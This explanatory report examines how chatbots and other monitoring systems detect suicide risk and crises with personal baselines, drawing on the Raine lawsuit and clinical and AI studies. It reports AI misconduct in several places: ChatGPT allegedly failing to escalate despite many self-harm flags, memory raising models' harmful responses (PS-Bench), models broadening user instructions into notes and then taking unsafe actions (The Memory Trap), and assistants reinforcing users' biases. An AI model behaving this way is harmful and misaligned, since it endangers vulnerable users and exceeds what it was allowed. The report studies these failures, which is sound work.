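A system could also count its own flags over time. The best-known example comes from a lawsuit against OpenAI by the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who died by suicide in April 2025. The figures in their *First Amended Complaint* are allegations that a court has yet to test. Hendrix (2025), in *Breaking Down the Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide*, quotes the same figures from the original complaint.

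The family alleges that OpenAI's moderation system scored each of Adam's messages and flagged 377 for self-harm. Of these, 181 scored above 50% confidence and 23 above 90%. Flagged messages rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April. On the day he died, he sent a photograph showing preparations for suicide, which allegedly scored 0%.

A threshold of 90% for single messages would have picked out only the 23. A weekly count can also use the weaker flags, which together are much stronger evidence than any one of them alone. If flags occurred at random, averaging 2.5 a week, there would be eight or more in a week about once every four and a half years. In practice one bad evening can produce several flags, so a designer would need a limit higher than eight, but 20 in a week would stand out under almost any rule.

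The warning could also have come well before April. Even if the system had flagged two or three messages a week from September to December, it would have had to flag an average of about 23 a week from January onwards to reach the total of 377.

However, a count also rises when someone simply writes more. The family alleges that Adam's use of ChatGPT grew until they exchanged more than 650 messages a day, so the share of his messages that were flagged may have risen much less than the number flagged. A detector should probably track both, along with the growth in use, which Morrin and colleagues would regard as itself a possible warning sign.

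A fixed limit of ten flags a week for every user would also have caught the rise, so the rise doesn't show that a personal baseline was necessary. The fixed limit could also have caught someone who was at 20 a week from the start. This is a single case, which lawyers assembled after the outcome was known. To judge either rule, researchers would need to know how many other users reach 20 flags a week because they are writing a novel, supporting a friend or talking through a past crisis.

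OpenAI disputes the family's account. In *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), it says the original complaint quoted selectively from chats that need more context. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025) reports OpenAI's defence that ChatGPT directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had described recurring suicidal thoughts from years before he used it. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* reports that families' lawsuits over deaths linked to ChatGPT were still before a San Francisco court in December 2026.

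If both sides' numbers are right, the system recognised danger in single messages hundreds of times, and ChatGPT often responded with a referral. The more serious failure would be that its response didn't get stronger as the flags added up. According to the family, ChatGPT's memory included Adam's age and the fact that he called ChatGPT his "primary lifeline", yet ChatGPT assumed innocent intent at each new request.

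### An assistant that remembers but mistimes its help

Min, Chandra and colleagues (2026), in *Remembering Is Not Enough*, tested what a chatbot with memory does after a crisis. Twenty-two people donated at least six months of their chatbot histories. The researchers turned these into 1,584 simulated users by varying each person's tone and knowledge of health. A language model then played each user through 60 sessions with an assistant that kept dated notes about them.

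Each simulation had three versions. One had no crisis. In the other two, the user had a scripted crisis halfway through, then either never mentioned it again or returned to it one to three times. The crisis involved suicidal thoughts, self-harm or severe anxiety. Counting every version and kind of crisis, there were 14,256 simulations.

Other language models judged whether the assistant's advice suited the user's stage of recovery. Advice counted as premature if it pushed long-term plans on someone still unsteady, and as lagging if it offered calming techniques to someone ready to plan ahead. With the help of three clinicians, the researchers also listed the support they expected in each session.

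| Measure | User never returned to the crisis | User returned to it |
|---|---|---|
| Premature advice | 20.8% | 14.9% |
| Expected support missing, anxiety | 82.7% | 66.8% |
| Expected support missing, self-harm | 61.4% | 38.3% |
| Expected support missing, suicidal thoughts | 59.3% | 30.8% |

The assistant gave advice that was bad in itself in only 1.8% of sessions. Its main failure was leaving things out, most often by not following up or not helping the user plan what to do next. It could keep notes on the crisis in both versions but did better when the user raised the subject, so it may have relied more on the user's prompting than on its notes.

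Some of the bad timing was specific to crises. In a separate comparison, 7.4% of the assistant's advice after a crisis was premature, compared with 2.3% in matched calm stretches of the same simulations. Its advice was most often premature when the user's recovery had stalled, at 18.4%, compared with 10.1% when recovery was going well.

The simulated users' everyday messages seem realistic. Reviewers who didn't know which messages were real judged that 87.9% of the simulated ones and 88.0% of the real ones fit the person. But the crises and recoveries were scripted, and real people may behave differently. The study used only one model as the assistant, the mid-sized Gemma 4, and the strongest current chatbots might do much better.

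The bigger limitation here is that every version of the assistant had a memory, so the study can't show whether the same assistant would have handled the aftermath of a crisis better or worse without a record of it. The study does show that an assistant can have that record and still handle the aftermath poorly.

It is also debatable whether every omission was a failure. Min and colleagues acknowledge that an unprompted question about a past crisis might prevent a relapse or be an unwelcome reminder, especially for someone who has chosen not to bring it up. ChatGPT uses OpenAI's safety summaries only when a serious concern arises, which largely avoids unwelcome reminders but also means the summaries would not normally prompt it to ask a week later how the user is doing.

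## When a person's usual state is itself dangerous

Comparing people with their own past works well if their past was safe. Otherwise it can fail in three ways. A system may learn the baseline when the person is already ill. It may keep updating the baseline during a slow decline, so that no single day looks unusual. Or a chatbot may make the user's condition worse, and the system may then treat that condition as normal.

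### When the baseline includes illness

*Baseline contamination* occurs when the data used to define a person's normal state include unhealthy or dangerous periods. Even a few days of illness can badly distort the baseline, because they raise the person's average and widen the spread around it.

Suppose someone's score rises by four standard deviations when they fall ill, and an alarm sounds at three. The table shows the z-score of a typical day of illness, depending on how much of the baseline came from earlier days of illness. It assumes scores vary as much from day to day in illness as in health.

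| Share of baseline days spent ill | Baseline average | Baseline spread | Z-score of a typical day of illness |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1.0 | 4.0 |
| 5% | 0.2 | 1.3 | 2.9 |
| 10% | 0.4 | 1.6 | 2.3 |
| 25% | 1.0 | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| All | 4.0 | 1.0 | 0 |

If even one in twenty of the days used to set a person's baseline is a day of illness, a typical day of illness will fall below the limit. Foy and colleagues' method for estimating blood-count setpoints reduces this problem, but only if the person was healthy most of the time. NORMA's approach is hard to apply to bleak messages because they have no agreed healthy range.

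Ana has sent a chatbot bleak messages for two years, so her whole baseline may come from a time when she was in danger. An alarm triggered by any change from that baseline would sound when she got better, and one triggered only by scores above it would not sound if she relapsed to her old level.

### Suicidal thoughts that stay high

*Digital phenotypes of real‐time suicidal ideation* (Kivelä, van der Does and colleagues, 2024) studied 82 adults in the Netherlands with recent suicidal thoughts or attempts. Four times a day for three weeks, a phone app asked them to rate their thoughts from 0 to 10. The researchers sorted the participants into three groups by how intense, frequent and variable those thoughts were, then asked them every week for a year about suicide attempts.

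The table gives each group's scores for active suicidal thoughts, meaning thoughts of killing oneself and the intention to act on them. The personal limit is the group's average plus three times its typical within-person standard deviation.

| Group | Average score | Within-person standard deviation | Average highest score | Personal limit | People who attempted suicide | Attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
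| High and frequent | 3.49 | 1.33 | 6.58 | 7.5 | 4 of 11 | 12 |
| Moderate and variable | 0.89 | 1.46 | 6.00 | 5.3 | 3 of 11 | 4 |
| Low and steady | 0.11 | 0.37 | 2.17 | 1.2 | 0 of 14 | 0 |

At their worst moment, a typical member of the low group would set off an alarm based on their own baseline, but a typical member of the high group would not. A limit of 3 for everyone would flag the high-group member and miss the low-group member. These are rough calculations from group averages, and individuals would differ. Only 36 participants had enough follow-up data, and only seven of them attempted suicide. The high and variable groups did not differ significantly in how many people made an attempt.

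Even so, the study shows how much information a personal z-score can discard, since about 67% of the variation in active suicidal thoughts was between people. *Variability and Influencing Factors of Suicidal Ideation in Adolescents* reports a share of 58% for suicidal thoughts overall in a younger group.

A very high average can make a personal alarm impossible to trigger. If the alarm is set at three standard deviations above a person's average, someone who averages 8 out of 10 with a standard deviation of 1 would have to score 11.

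Researchers disagree about whether steady or changeable suicidal thoughts are more dangerous. In *Digital Phenotyping of Suicidal Thoughts*, Kleiman, Turner and colleagues monitored 51 adults who had attempted suicide in the past year. People whose thoughts were intense and steady were the most likely to have made an attempt in the month before the study. The difference was not significant in a second sample of 32 hospital patients. Because the attempts came before the monitoring, the steady thoughts may have been an effect of the attempts.

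Kivelä and colleagues cite a pilot study of hospital patients in which variability predicted suicide attempts after discharge better than average intensity did. They had expected the variable group in their own study to be at the highest risk, but it wasn't. A detector should probably measure both level and variability, since neither can replace the other.

### Chronic suicidality

Psychiatrists have long treated patients who are suicidal for years. Many have borderline personality disorder, which involves unstable moods and relationships and impulsive behaviour. Paris (2019), in *Suicidality in Borderline Personality Disorder*, writes that these patients may consider suicide every day for months or years. The thoughts intensify or ease with the level of stress in their lives.

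This level is dangerous even when it is constant. Retrospective studies found that up to 10% of patients died by suicide, while prospective studies found 3–6%. Paris argues that suicidal thoughts are too common in this group to predict which patients will kill themselves. The deaths tend to come late, often after years of unsuccessful treatment, rather than when patients are young and frequently visiting emergency departments.

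Paris opposes treating each expression of suicidal thoughts as an emergency. No controlled studies show that hospital admission prevents suicide in these patients. Repeated admissions can interrupt their therapy and make them lose their jobs, and may reinforce the behaviour that led to admission. Paris would instead offer structured psychotherapy outside hospital and accept what clinicians call a calculated risk.

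With that approach, staff may stop noticing when a patient gets worse. *Treatment of patients with borderline personality disorder in the emergency room* (Bouchard-Boivin, Hudon and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 12 studies and concluded that it is difficult to tell an imminent attempt from a patient's chronic suicidal thoughts. In an audit of 583 patients in Melbourne, patients averaged almost five emergency visits a year, and the most frequent visitors were less likely to be admitted. In another Australian study, about a quarter of people with the disorder who died by suicide had been to an emergency department in the six weeks before their death.

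Staff may have become used to the frequent visitors, or may have been following advice to avoid repeated admissions. The audit can't distinguish between these explanations, but it suggests that replacing an algorithm with a person would not necessarily solve the problem of a dangerous baseline.

*Treatment policy for female adolescents in the grip of chronic suicidality* summarises Dutch guidelines, which say that clinicians should always take chronic suicidal behaviour seriously but be cautious about responding with immediate safety measures. Clinicians should look for the causes of the distress over a long period, and consider more intensive care when an acute risk appears on top of the chronic one.

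### A baseline that follows a slow decline

An updating baseline can absorb *drift*, a slow change in a person's readings, even if the person was healthy at the start. Suppose the baseline is a running average, like the one in a control chart, that moves 5% of the way towards each new daily reading, and the person's readings rise by 0.1 standard deviations a day. Each day the rise adds 0.1 to the gap between the reading and the baseline, and the update removes 5% of the gap. The gap levels off at two standard deviations, because 5% of two is 0.1.

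Ignoring random noise, the table compares this baseline with one that the system froze before the decline began. All figures are in standard deviations.

| Day | Total rise | Gap from updating baseline | Gap from frozen baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| 30 | 3.0 | 1.6 | 3.0 |
| 60 | 6.0 | 1.9 | 6.0 |
| 90 | 9.0 | 2.0 | 9.0 |

An alarm set at three standard deviations sounds on day 30 with the frozen baseline but never sounds with the updating one, even though the person has moved nine standard deviations by day 90. The gap between the person's state and the updating baseline settles at the daily rise divided by the update rate, so a steady rise of less than 0.15 standard deviations a day would never set off the alarm, however long it lasted.

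Random noise makes the result less clear-cut because it pushes some readings over the limit. If readings vary by one standard deviation from day to day, about one in six would cross the limit once the gap had settled at two standard deviations. A designer watching for this might notice the extra alarms, but they would not become more frequent as the person got worse.

Many systems also update the spread, which makes the problem much worse. The steady gap counts as extra variability, so the estimated spread would grow to about 2.2 times its original size. The usual reading would then have a z-score of only about 0.9, and random noise would almost never push a reading's z-score past three.

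### The boiling-frog experiments

*The Boiling Frog Threshold* (Hong, 2026) tested whether simulated robots miss gradual changes, like the frog in the popular story that doesn't notice its water heating until it is too late. Hong trained four robots to move and a neural network to predict each robot's next sensor readings. After 300 normal steps, Hong gradually corrupted the readings and recorded whether a detector flagged the growing prediction errors in the remaining 700 steps.

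The detectors used three methods: checking for a high average error, for unusually variable errors, and for individual errors above a percentile of the normal ones. With each, detection rose sharply from almost 0% to almost 100% once the drift passed a certain speed. Slower drift was lost in normal variation.

The detectors compared new errors with a fixed baseline from before the drift, so their misses came from noise, and freezing the baseline would not have prevented them. A better prediction network did not help much either. Its errors were smaller, but their normal spread was also smaller, so the z-scores hardly changed.

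One robot, a single-legged hopper, often fell before any detector responded. At one drift speed, it fell after an average of 25 steps, while the detector needed about 50 steps of data. The hopper was already unstable and fell about half the time with almost no drift. Still, a detector for people could have the same problem if a crisis develops faster than the detector collects evidence.

Hong also found that no detector caught drift that swung evenly up and down, and concludes that this kind of monitoring cannot detect such drift. But the comparison with steady drift is unfair. At the same intensity setting, steady drift grew to 700 times the peak of the swinging drift by the end of a run, so the swinging drift may often have been too small to detect.

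The experiments used robots with artificial sensor faults, so the thresholds can't be applied to people. The experiments are useful mainly as a warning that freezing the baseline doesn't make slow changes easy to see.

### When memories make a harmful request look normal

A chatbot with memory may have no numerical baseline, but its memories can still affect which requests it treats as ordinary. *When Personalization Legitimizes Risks* (Guo, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of this called PS-Bench, which gave assistants harmful requests with and without memories from everyday conversations about things like hobbies, work and plans. The memories contained nothing harmful.

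The researchers tested GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Qwen3-235B, Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-V3.2, each with five memory systems. GPT-4o gave harmful responses to 14.5% of the requests without memory and 24.5% to 29.3% with it. The average rate rose with memory for every model and memory system, by 16% to 244% of its starting value.

For requests about self-harm, GPT-4o's rate rose from 5% to between 11% and 17%. DeepSeek-V3.2's rose from 1% to between 20% and 40%.

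Guo and colleagues think the memories supplied an innocent explanation for the request. When they added conversations on a single theme, such as depression or money problems, harmful responses increased mainly for requests related to that theme. In a harder version of the test, they reworded the requests to suit each simulated user. With the model and memory system they highlight, the rate of harmful responses rose most for a user who had lost close relatives and friends and relied heavily on the assistant for emotional support, and least for one who mostly discussed daily routines.

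This is worrying for crisis detection, because a user's grief should usually make an assistant more careful with a dangerous request. But PS-Bench used partly invented histories and single requests, and it measured harmful answers, not missed crises. The models it tested are also old by current standards.

Newer models have related problems. *The Memory Trap* (Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues, November 2026) tested six models, including recent Claude models and GPT-5.6. In one experiment, a user described a painful event, such as losing a pet, and asked for kindness. The model wrote a note about this, and the researchers gave it the note in a new session. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then missed 29% of the errors in the user's mathematics, up from 22% without the note.

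In another experiment, users told an assistant to stop asking for confirmation during minor coding chores. When Sonnet 4.6 had its own notes from those chores, it took unsafe actions in 66–81% of simulated high-stakes tasks, compared with under 1% without the notes. Opus 4.7 did so in 35–58%. The researchers checked 599 of these notes and found that 93% were broader than the users' original instructions.

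The study did not test suicidal users, but the same mistake could be dangerous for them. Someone might say on a difficult evening that they are only venting and don't want a helpline number. If the assistant recorded this as a permanent preference, it might withhold the number months later in a real crisis.

Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Remembering More, Risking More*, gave assistants the same test requests after different amounts of harmless history. As the history grew, the assistants made more mistakes, such as revealing one patient's details to another. On test requests chosen because they tended to cause mistakes, systems that searched widely through old memories reached error rates of roughly 30–50%, while a system limited to recent memories usually stayed at 10–20%.

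Keeping only recent memories would therefore reduce this problem, but it would make a slow decline harder to detect.

### When the chatbot changes the user

A chatbot can also help create the state it later treats as normal. Suppose a user suspects that colleagues are plotting against them. The chatbot agrees, stores the suspicion as a fact, and refers to it in later conversations. The user becomes more certain and mentions the plot every day. A detector that keeps updating its baseline would eventually treat daily talk of a plot as usual for this person.

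Researchers have found evidence for the early steps in this sequence. *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on cases in which stored memories could lead a chatbot to reinforce a user's biases, and the median model failed 97% of them. *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models and found that user profiles and retrieved memories made excessive agreement worse. *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* (2026) describes assistants that rewrite a user's claim as guidance for themselves and then apply it to unrelated subjects.

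None of these studies followed real users to see whether the agreement changed their state, or whether a detector then adjusted to the change. The logs of long delusional conversations make the sequence plausible, but we can't tell from them how often it happens. A company could learn more by randomly turning memory off for some consenting users and comparing how the two groups changed.

This failure is hard to fix with better statistics, because a chatbot has no data from before the person started using it. A baseline from the first few weeks is the closest substitute, but some people start using a chatbot because they are already in trouble. Comparing users with their peers may not help either, because if a new version makes everyone more dependent on the chatbot, each user will still look normal next to the others.

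### What absolute limits cost

An absolute limit is the most direct protection against a dangerous baseline, because it would flag Ana no matter how long she had been at risk. It also works if illness has contaminated the baseline or the chatbot has influenced it.

The drawback is many repeated flags. Suppose a system applied a limit of 3 to the ratings in Kivelä and colleagues' study. If the scores of a typical member of the high group followed a bell curve, about 64% of them would exceed the limit, producing about 18 flags a week at four ratings a day. Sending the person to hospital each time would be the kind of response that Paris considers counterproductive.

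As with separate ratings of chronic and acute risk, a system could offer long-term support when risk is steadily high and reserve urgent measures for a further rise or a specific plan. But detecting a further rise still requires a baseline or a second, higher threshold, and even clinicians find such rises hard to recognise.

Absolute limits are also slow to detect a decline in someone whose usual score is low. A typical member of the low group averages 0.11, with a standard deviation of 0.37. If that person's score rose by 0.1 standard deviations a day, it would reach an absolute limit of 3 on day 79. An alarm based on a frozen baseline would sound on day 30, at a score of 1.2. The earlier alarm might be valuable, but a rise to 1.2 out of 10 might also be harmless.

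### What frozen baselines cost

Freezing a baseline keeps it from drifting with a person's readings, but it also keeps the system from adjusting to harmless changes. With one independent reading a day and an alarm set at three standard deviations, a new job that permanently moves someone's readings by one standard deviation would raise false alarms from about one a year to about eight. A change of two standard deviations would raise them to nearly 60.

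Someone therefore has to decide when to replace the frozen baseline. Freezing also makes any contamination permanent. Freezing is safest when a clinician can confirm that the person was well when the baseline was recorded, as doctors can before a planned treatment. A chatbot company rarely has that information.

A compromise is to keep one frozen average and one updating average, and raise a flag when they move apart. The control charts described earlier work this way. In the drift example, the updating average would be one standard deviation above the frozen one by day 24. That gap is about six times the average's normal random variation, so it would be strong evidence of a lasting change, but it wouldn't show whether the change was harmful.

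### What a gap between the baseline and the test period costs

A system can also keep updating the baseline but leave out the most recent readings. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) developed an outbreak-detection method, C2, that compares today's number of cases with the average from seven earlier days, skipping the two days in between. The first cases of an outbreak therefore don't immediately raise the average.

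A two-day gap can be enough to detect an outbreak that grows quickly, but detecting a slow decline in one person requires a much longer gap. In the drift example, C2's seven-day average would settle only 0.6 standard deviations behind the latest reading. The next table adds gaps of different lengths to the slower baseline that moves 5% a day, again ignoring random noise.

| Days left out | Where the gap in readings settles (standard deviations) | Day the alarm sounds |
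|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | Never |
| 7 | 2.7 | Never |
| 14 | 3.4 | 46 |
| 28 | 4.8 | 31 |
| Frozen baseline | Keeps growing | 30 |

Leaving out 28 days works almost as well as freezing the baseline, and the system can still eventually adjust to a new job. But it can miss a slow decline. If the score rose by only 0.05 standard deviations a day, the difference would settle at 2.4 and the alarm would never sound. A frozen baseline would detect the same decline on day 60.

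A 28-day gap also adds four weeks to the cold start. False alarms after a harmless change last longer because the baseline takes at least four weeks to begin adjusting. The system must also store each daily score until it is old enough to enter the baseline, whereas with a simple running average it could delete each score immediately.

### What human review costs

A human reviewer who periodically reads a user's whole record may notice that the user's usual state is dangerous. At 15 minutes per user every three months, reviewing a million users would take a million hours a year, or more than 500 full-time reviewers. Reviewing only the 1,500 or so users in a million who show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent would take about 1,500 hours a year, or roughly one full-time reviewer. This narrower review would miss users in a slow decline who had not yet said anything explicit.

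Reviewers can also get used to a bad situation, as emergency staff may with frequent visitors. Under the Dutch guidelines, clinicians should use supervision regularly and watch for their own feelings of powerlessness and anger. A chatbot company could rotate its reviewers and show them the user's actual scores and earliest readings, since a z-score near zero would look reassuring even if the user's usual state is dangerous. It should also tell them when the baseline last changed.

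More people would then read very private conversations, and a reviewer who has never met the user may misunderstand them.

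## Who gets the false alarms and who is missed

A detector can be accurate overall but much less accurate for some users than for others. Suppose a designer sets a population threshold two standard deviations above the average score of one group of healthy users. If the scores follow a bell curve, the threshold flags 2.3% of that group. A second healthy group has the same spread of scores, but its average is half a standard deviation higher for a harmless reason, such as dialect or a taste for dark jokes. The same threshold flags 6.7% of this group, almost three times the rate of the first.

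The second group gets more of the false alarms, but the threshold misses a larger share of crises in the first group. If a crisis raises anyone's score by three standard deviations, the threshold catches 84% of crises in the first group and 93% in the second.

### Blood pressure and fever in older patients

Emond, Cheung and colleagues (2026), in *Older age and sex differences in the proportion of vital signs*, measured how often common vital-sign limits flagged patients of different ages and sexes among 123,420 patients at a Montreal hospital. They used one set of readings per patient, which for inpatients was the last set before discharge, when most people should be stable. A systolic blood pressure limit of 140 mmHg, the usual definition of hypertension, flagged 13.3% of women aged 45–54 and 39.8% of women aged 85 and over. Among men, the share rose from 20.3% to 34.8% between the same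 age groups.

The researchers also calculated limits that would flag only the highest 2.5% of each group. For women, that limit was 158 mmHg in the youngest group and 178 in the oldest. Such limits flag an equal share of every group, but they are fair only if the higher pressure in old age is harmless, and it may not be. Arteries stiffen with age, which raises both blood pressure and the risk of damage to the heart, brain and kidneys. The study has no data on what happened to the patients, so it can't show how many of the extra flags were false alarms.

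A fixed temperature limit has the opposite problem, because it can miss people whose usual temperature is low, and older people tend to have lower temperatures. A limit of 37.8°C flagged at most 0.3% of any group. Someone who is usually at 36.0°C must warm by 1.8°C to reach it, while someone who is usually at 36.8°C must warm by only 1.0°C. Measuring each person's rise from their own baseline would treat them more equally.

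### Misread dialects and communities

Text detectors can similarly shift the scores of people who write in a particular dialect. *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger* (Dorn, Chance and colleagues, 2025) tested emotion classifiers on 875 tweets from Los Angeles, about half of them rich in features of African American Vernacular English. Among tweets that contained no anger, SpanEmo, a popular classifier, detected it in 60% of those in the dialect and 25% of the others. GPT-4o-mini made this mistake less often overall, but 2.8 times as often on tweets in the dialect as on the others. It also missed joy four times as often in the dialect tweets.

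The tweets are from 2010–2014, and only one or two fluent speakers judged each tweet in the dialect, so the exact figures are uncertain. Anger is also not the same as a crisis, but a system that looks for threats of violence could easily make the same error.

An individual baseline would fully remove this offset only if it were the same in every message, and it probably isn't. Dorn and colleagues found that profanity influenced both the classifiers and the annotators who didn't speak the dialect more than it influenced fluent speakers. A user who swears only with close friends or when excited would therefore still look angrier than usual on days when they swear.

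In some tests, models overestimate distress in every group. Aquilina, Li and Lin (2026), in *Whose Assessment of Distress?*, collected 9,587 judgements of posts from six Reddit communities, including ones for veterans, mothers and non-binary people. When members of the relevant group saw no distress or mild distress, models with downloadable weights matched their judgements 31–44% of the time, mostly because the models overestimated the distress. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro also overestimated distress in these posts, while Claude Opus 4 was more conservative.

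The models' errors differed from those of human outsiders. People from outside each group, who didn't know where the posts came from, overestimated distress in 18% of cases and underestimated it in 19%. Telling a model about the community reduced its overestimates but could make it underestimate instead. Most of the posts were found by searching for signs of distress, so the error rates may differ for ordinary messages.

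A community's judgement is a useful standard for what its members mean, but it can't establish whether someone is in danger. Aquilina and colleagues cite research in which veterans reported fewer symptoms than civilians despite more exposure to trauma, partly because of stigma. If stoicism is normal in a community, its members may overlook the same people a detector does.

### When the score doesn't follow the person's state

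Changing the threshold can correct a score that is too high for a whole group, but it does little when the score contains little information about that group. *Key language markers of depression on social media depend on race* (Rai, Stade and colleagues, 2024) compared Facebook posts with depression questionnaires from 868 Americans, half of them Black and half White, matched by age and gender. White participants used "I", "me" and "my" more often the more depressed they were. Black participants used these words more than White participants overall, but their use didn't vary with depression.

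The researchers then trained models to predict depression from language.

| Training data | Correlation with depression, White participants | Correlation with depression, Black participants |
|---|---|---|
| Posts by White participants | 0.392 | 0.132 |
| Posts by Black participants | 0.204 | 0.126 |

The best model explained about 15% of the variation in depression among White participants and under 2% among Black participants, based on the squared correlations. Training only on Black participants' posts didn't help, so collecting more representative data, the usual remedy, may not be enough.

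Rai and colleagues suggest that depression may not show in Black people's language, or may show in features they didn't measure. De Freitas (2024) replies in *Do “Black individuals” really display no linguistic markers of depression?* that the setting may explain the result. Facebook posts are public, and people who expect prejudice have good reason to avoid mentioning an illness there. They might disclose much more in a private conversation with a chatbot, and newer language models might understand it better.

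Another reason for caution is that Rai and colleagues compared people with each other at one time, and, as Molenaar emphasised, differences between people are not the same as change within a person. A Black user's writing could change a great deal when that user becomes depressed, even if no single marker separates depressed Black users from others. An individual baseline might work in that case where a population model fails. But if the user's score doesn't change with depression, a baseline will only raise the system's confidence that nothing has changed.

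Newer tests give some support to De Freitas. Junias, Kini and Chaspari (2025), in *Assessing Algorithmic Bias in Language-Based Depression Detection*, gave transcripts of clinical interviews and one labelled example to GPT-4o-mini. The model's balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, was 0.84 for African American participants, 0.69 for Hispanic participants and 0.66 for White participants. But only nine of the African American participants and three of the Hispanic participants were depressed, far too few to show that the problem has gone away.

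*When Symptoms Are Not Enough* (Zhu, Korhummel and colleagues, 2026) used a larger sample of 555 interviews and had a clinical diagnosis for each person. The differences by race depended on the model. For anxiety disorders, GPT-5 Mini was right about 69% of White participants and 56% of non-White participants, while GPT-4.1 Mini was right about 71% of both. The study combined all non-White participants into one group, which could hide differences among them.

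All five models classified depression more accurately in men than in women, but that doesn't necessarily mean they detected it better in men. Only 14.6% of the participants had depression, so a model that always predicted no depression would have been right about 85% of the time, and the best model was right 86% of the time. If a smaller share of the men were depressed, a model that rarely detected depression would look more accurate for men.

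Zhu and colleagues also found that when GPT-4.1 Mini missed anxiety or post-traumatic stress disorder, its written explanation often mentioned symptoms but added that the person was coping, was functioning or had support. These explanations don't prove how the model reached its answers, but people who describe their lives as under control may be at particular risk of being missed.

### People who fluctuate

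Individual baselines can also produce unequal false alarm rates. Some systems calculate each person's average from their own data but take the spread from other people's, as in the glucose example. With limits two standard deviations above and below the average, such a system flags 4.6% of days for a typical healthy person and 32% for someone who fluctuates twice as much.

Learning each person's own spread equalises false alarm rates but creates a different inequality. In the table, a crisis is assumed to raise the score by three times the typical person's standard deviation.

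| Person's usual fluctuation | False alarms, common spread | Crisis days caught, common spread | False alarms, own spread | Crisis days caught, own spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half the typical amount | Under 0.01% | 98% | 4.6% | Nearly 100% |
| Typical | 4.6% | 84% | 4.6% | 84% |
| Twice the typical amount | 32% | 70% | 4.6% | 31% |

With the fairer false-alarm rate, the system misses more than half of the crisis days it used to catch for the person who fluctuates most. No choice of limits can give this person both the typical false-alarm rate and the typical sensitivity, because the same crisis is harder to distinguish from their ordinary days.

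This matters because unstable moods are part of some conditions with a high risk of suicide, such as borderline personality disorder. Irregular routines can have a similar effect in people without any illness. Henson and colleagues suspected this of the students among their healthy volunteers, and shift workers and parents of new babies might have the same problem. Most studies of phone monitoring come from high-income countries, so there is less evidence about how these systems perform elsewhere.

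### New, occasional and shared accounts

A personal range can have the same false-alarm rate for everyone and still detect changes much more reliably in frequent users. Suppose a system calculates each person's 95% range from their own readings, with wider limits when the history is short. It would flag a rise of three standard deviations 55% of the time after five readings, 72% after ten and 81% after thirty. Someone who writes weekly would take months longer to reach the higher detection rates than someone who writes daily.

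More time doesn't give everyone a reliable baseline. Some people open a chatbot only when they are in trouble, so all their readings come from bad days. Others regularly start new accounts or use the chatbot without logging in, so little history builds up. Partial pooling gives newcomers a usable estimate, but it starts them near the population average. Newcomers from a group whose scores are higher for harmless reasons therefore get extra false alarms until their own history outweighs that average.

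Sharing an account can hide a crisis. If two people use one account equally often and their usual scores are three standard deviations apart, the account's average is halfway between them, and its spread is about 1.8 times that of either person. If the lower-scoring person then deteriorates to the other's usual level, the z-score against the account's baseline is only 0.8. Such scores are normal for the account, so the system can't detect that they are new for the person typing. Households with fewer devices probably share more accounts, so this error could fall mainly on poorer users.

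### When personalisation makes a group worse off

Suriyakumar, Ghassemi and Ustun (2022), in *When Personalization Harms Performance*, show that extra personal information can make predictions worse for some of the people who provide it. They compared models personalised by group characteristics, such as age and sex, with generic models that didn't use this information.

In one of their examples, a model screens 1,152 people for sleep apnoea. Adding age and sex to the model reduced the overall error rate on the training data from 20.4% to 19.4%, but the effect differed greatly between groups.

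| Group | Error, generic model | Error, personalised model |
|---|---|---|
| Women under 30 | 38.1% | 26.8% |
| Men under 30 | 23.9% | 26.7% |
| Women 30 to 60 | 30.3% | 29.1% |
| Men 30 to 60 | 15.4% | 15.2% |
| Women over 60 | 19.3% | 21.9% |
| Men over 60 | 11.0% | 8.2% |

Because training minimises the total error, a model can improve overall while getting worse for one group. A simple model may add one amount to the score for being young and another for being female. If young women are at low risk, the two additions give them a score that is far too high. The model still reduces the total error if it corrects more error among young men and older women than it creates among young women.

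Suriyakumar and colleagues propose two conditions for what they call fair use. Each group should get predictions at least as accurate as it would from the generic model, and no group should get more accurate predictions by claiming to belong to another. In four of the six clinical datasets they tested, the standard method gave at least one group a significantly higher error rate than the conditions allow. They used a 10% significance level, so a few individual violations may be due to chance.

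In a separate test on patients with acute kidney injury, a model that used race and sex to predict death was less accurate than a model without that information for Black men and for men in the "other" race category. The error rate of the model that used race and sex would have been 5.6 percentage points lower for men in the "other" category if they had reported a different race.

These models personalise by group, so the results don't show that individual baselines harm anyone. But a company could easily apply the same test to individual baselines by running its detector with and without them and comparing the errors for new users, occasional users, people with volatile moods and people whose usual scores are high. Ana's two years of bleak messages might make a baseline less accurate for her than a population threshold, in which case she would have given up her privacy for worse protection.

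As a remedy, Suriyakumar and colleagues suggest giving each group whichever model is most accurate for it. That works only if there is enough data to tell which model that is, and some groups of users will have very few confirmed crises.

### Difference from the norm and harm

All these comparisons assume that someone knows which flags are correct. This is harder to know when the people a detector flags as unusual don't agree that anything is wrong. *Neurodiversity-Aware Multimodal Affective Computing for Neurodevelopmental Assessment* (Pomianek and Łęźniak-Seruga, 2026) addresses this problem in systems that assess autism and related conditions from video, speech and body sensors. It proposes a design and reports no new data.

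They mainly criticise *normative bias*, which means treating distance from the population norm as sufficient evidence that a person is doing badly. Some autistic people make repetitive movements to calm themselves, so more of these movements may mean someone is coping well with a stressful room. Others hide their autistic traits in company and look more typical without feeling any better. A detector that equates typical behaviour with wellbeing could wrongly flag the first group and miss distress in the second.

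Comparing people with their own past avoids that mistake, but Pomianek and Łęźniak-Seruga warn against assuming that someone's usual behaviour is healthy or what the person would prefer. A personal baseline only describes how someone has behaved. In their example, two people both score 0.50 on a measure. One usually scores 0.44 and the other 0.52, each with a standard deviation of 0.02. Their z-scores are therefore 3 and −1, although both are one standard deviation above the population average. The first person has clearly changed, but the z-score doesn't show whether the change is for better or worse.

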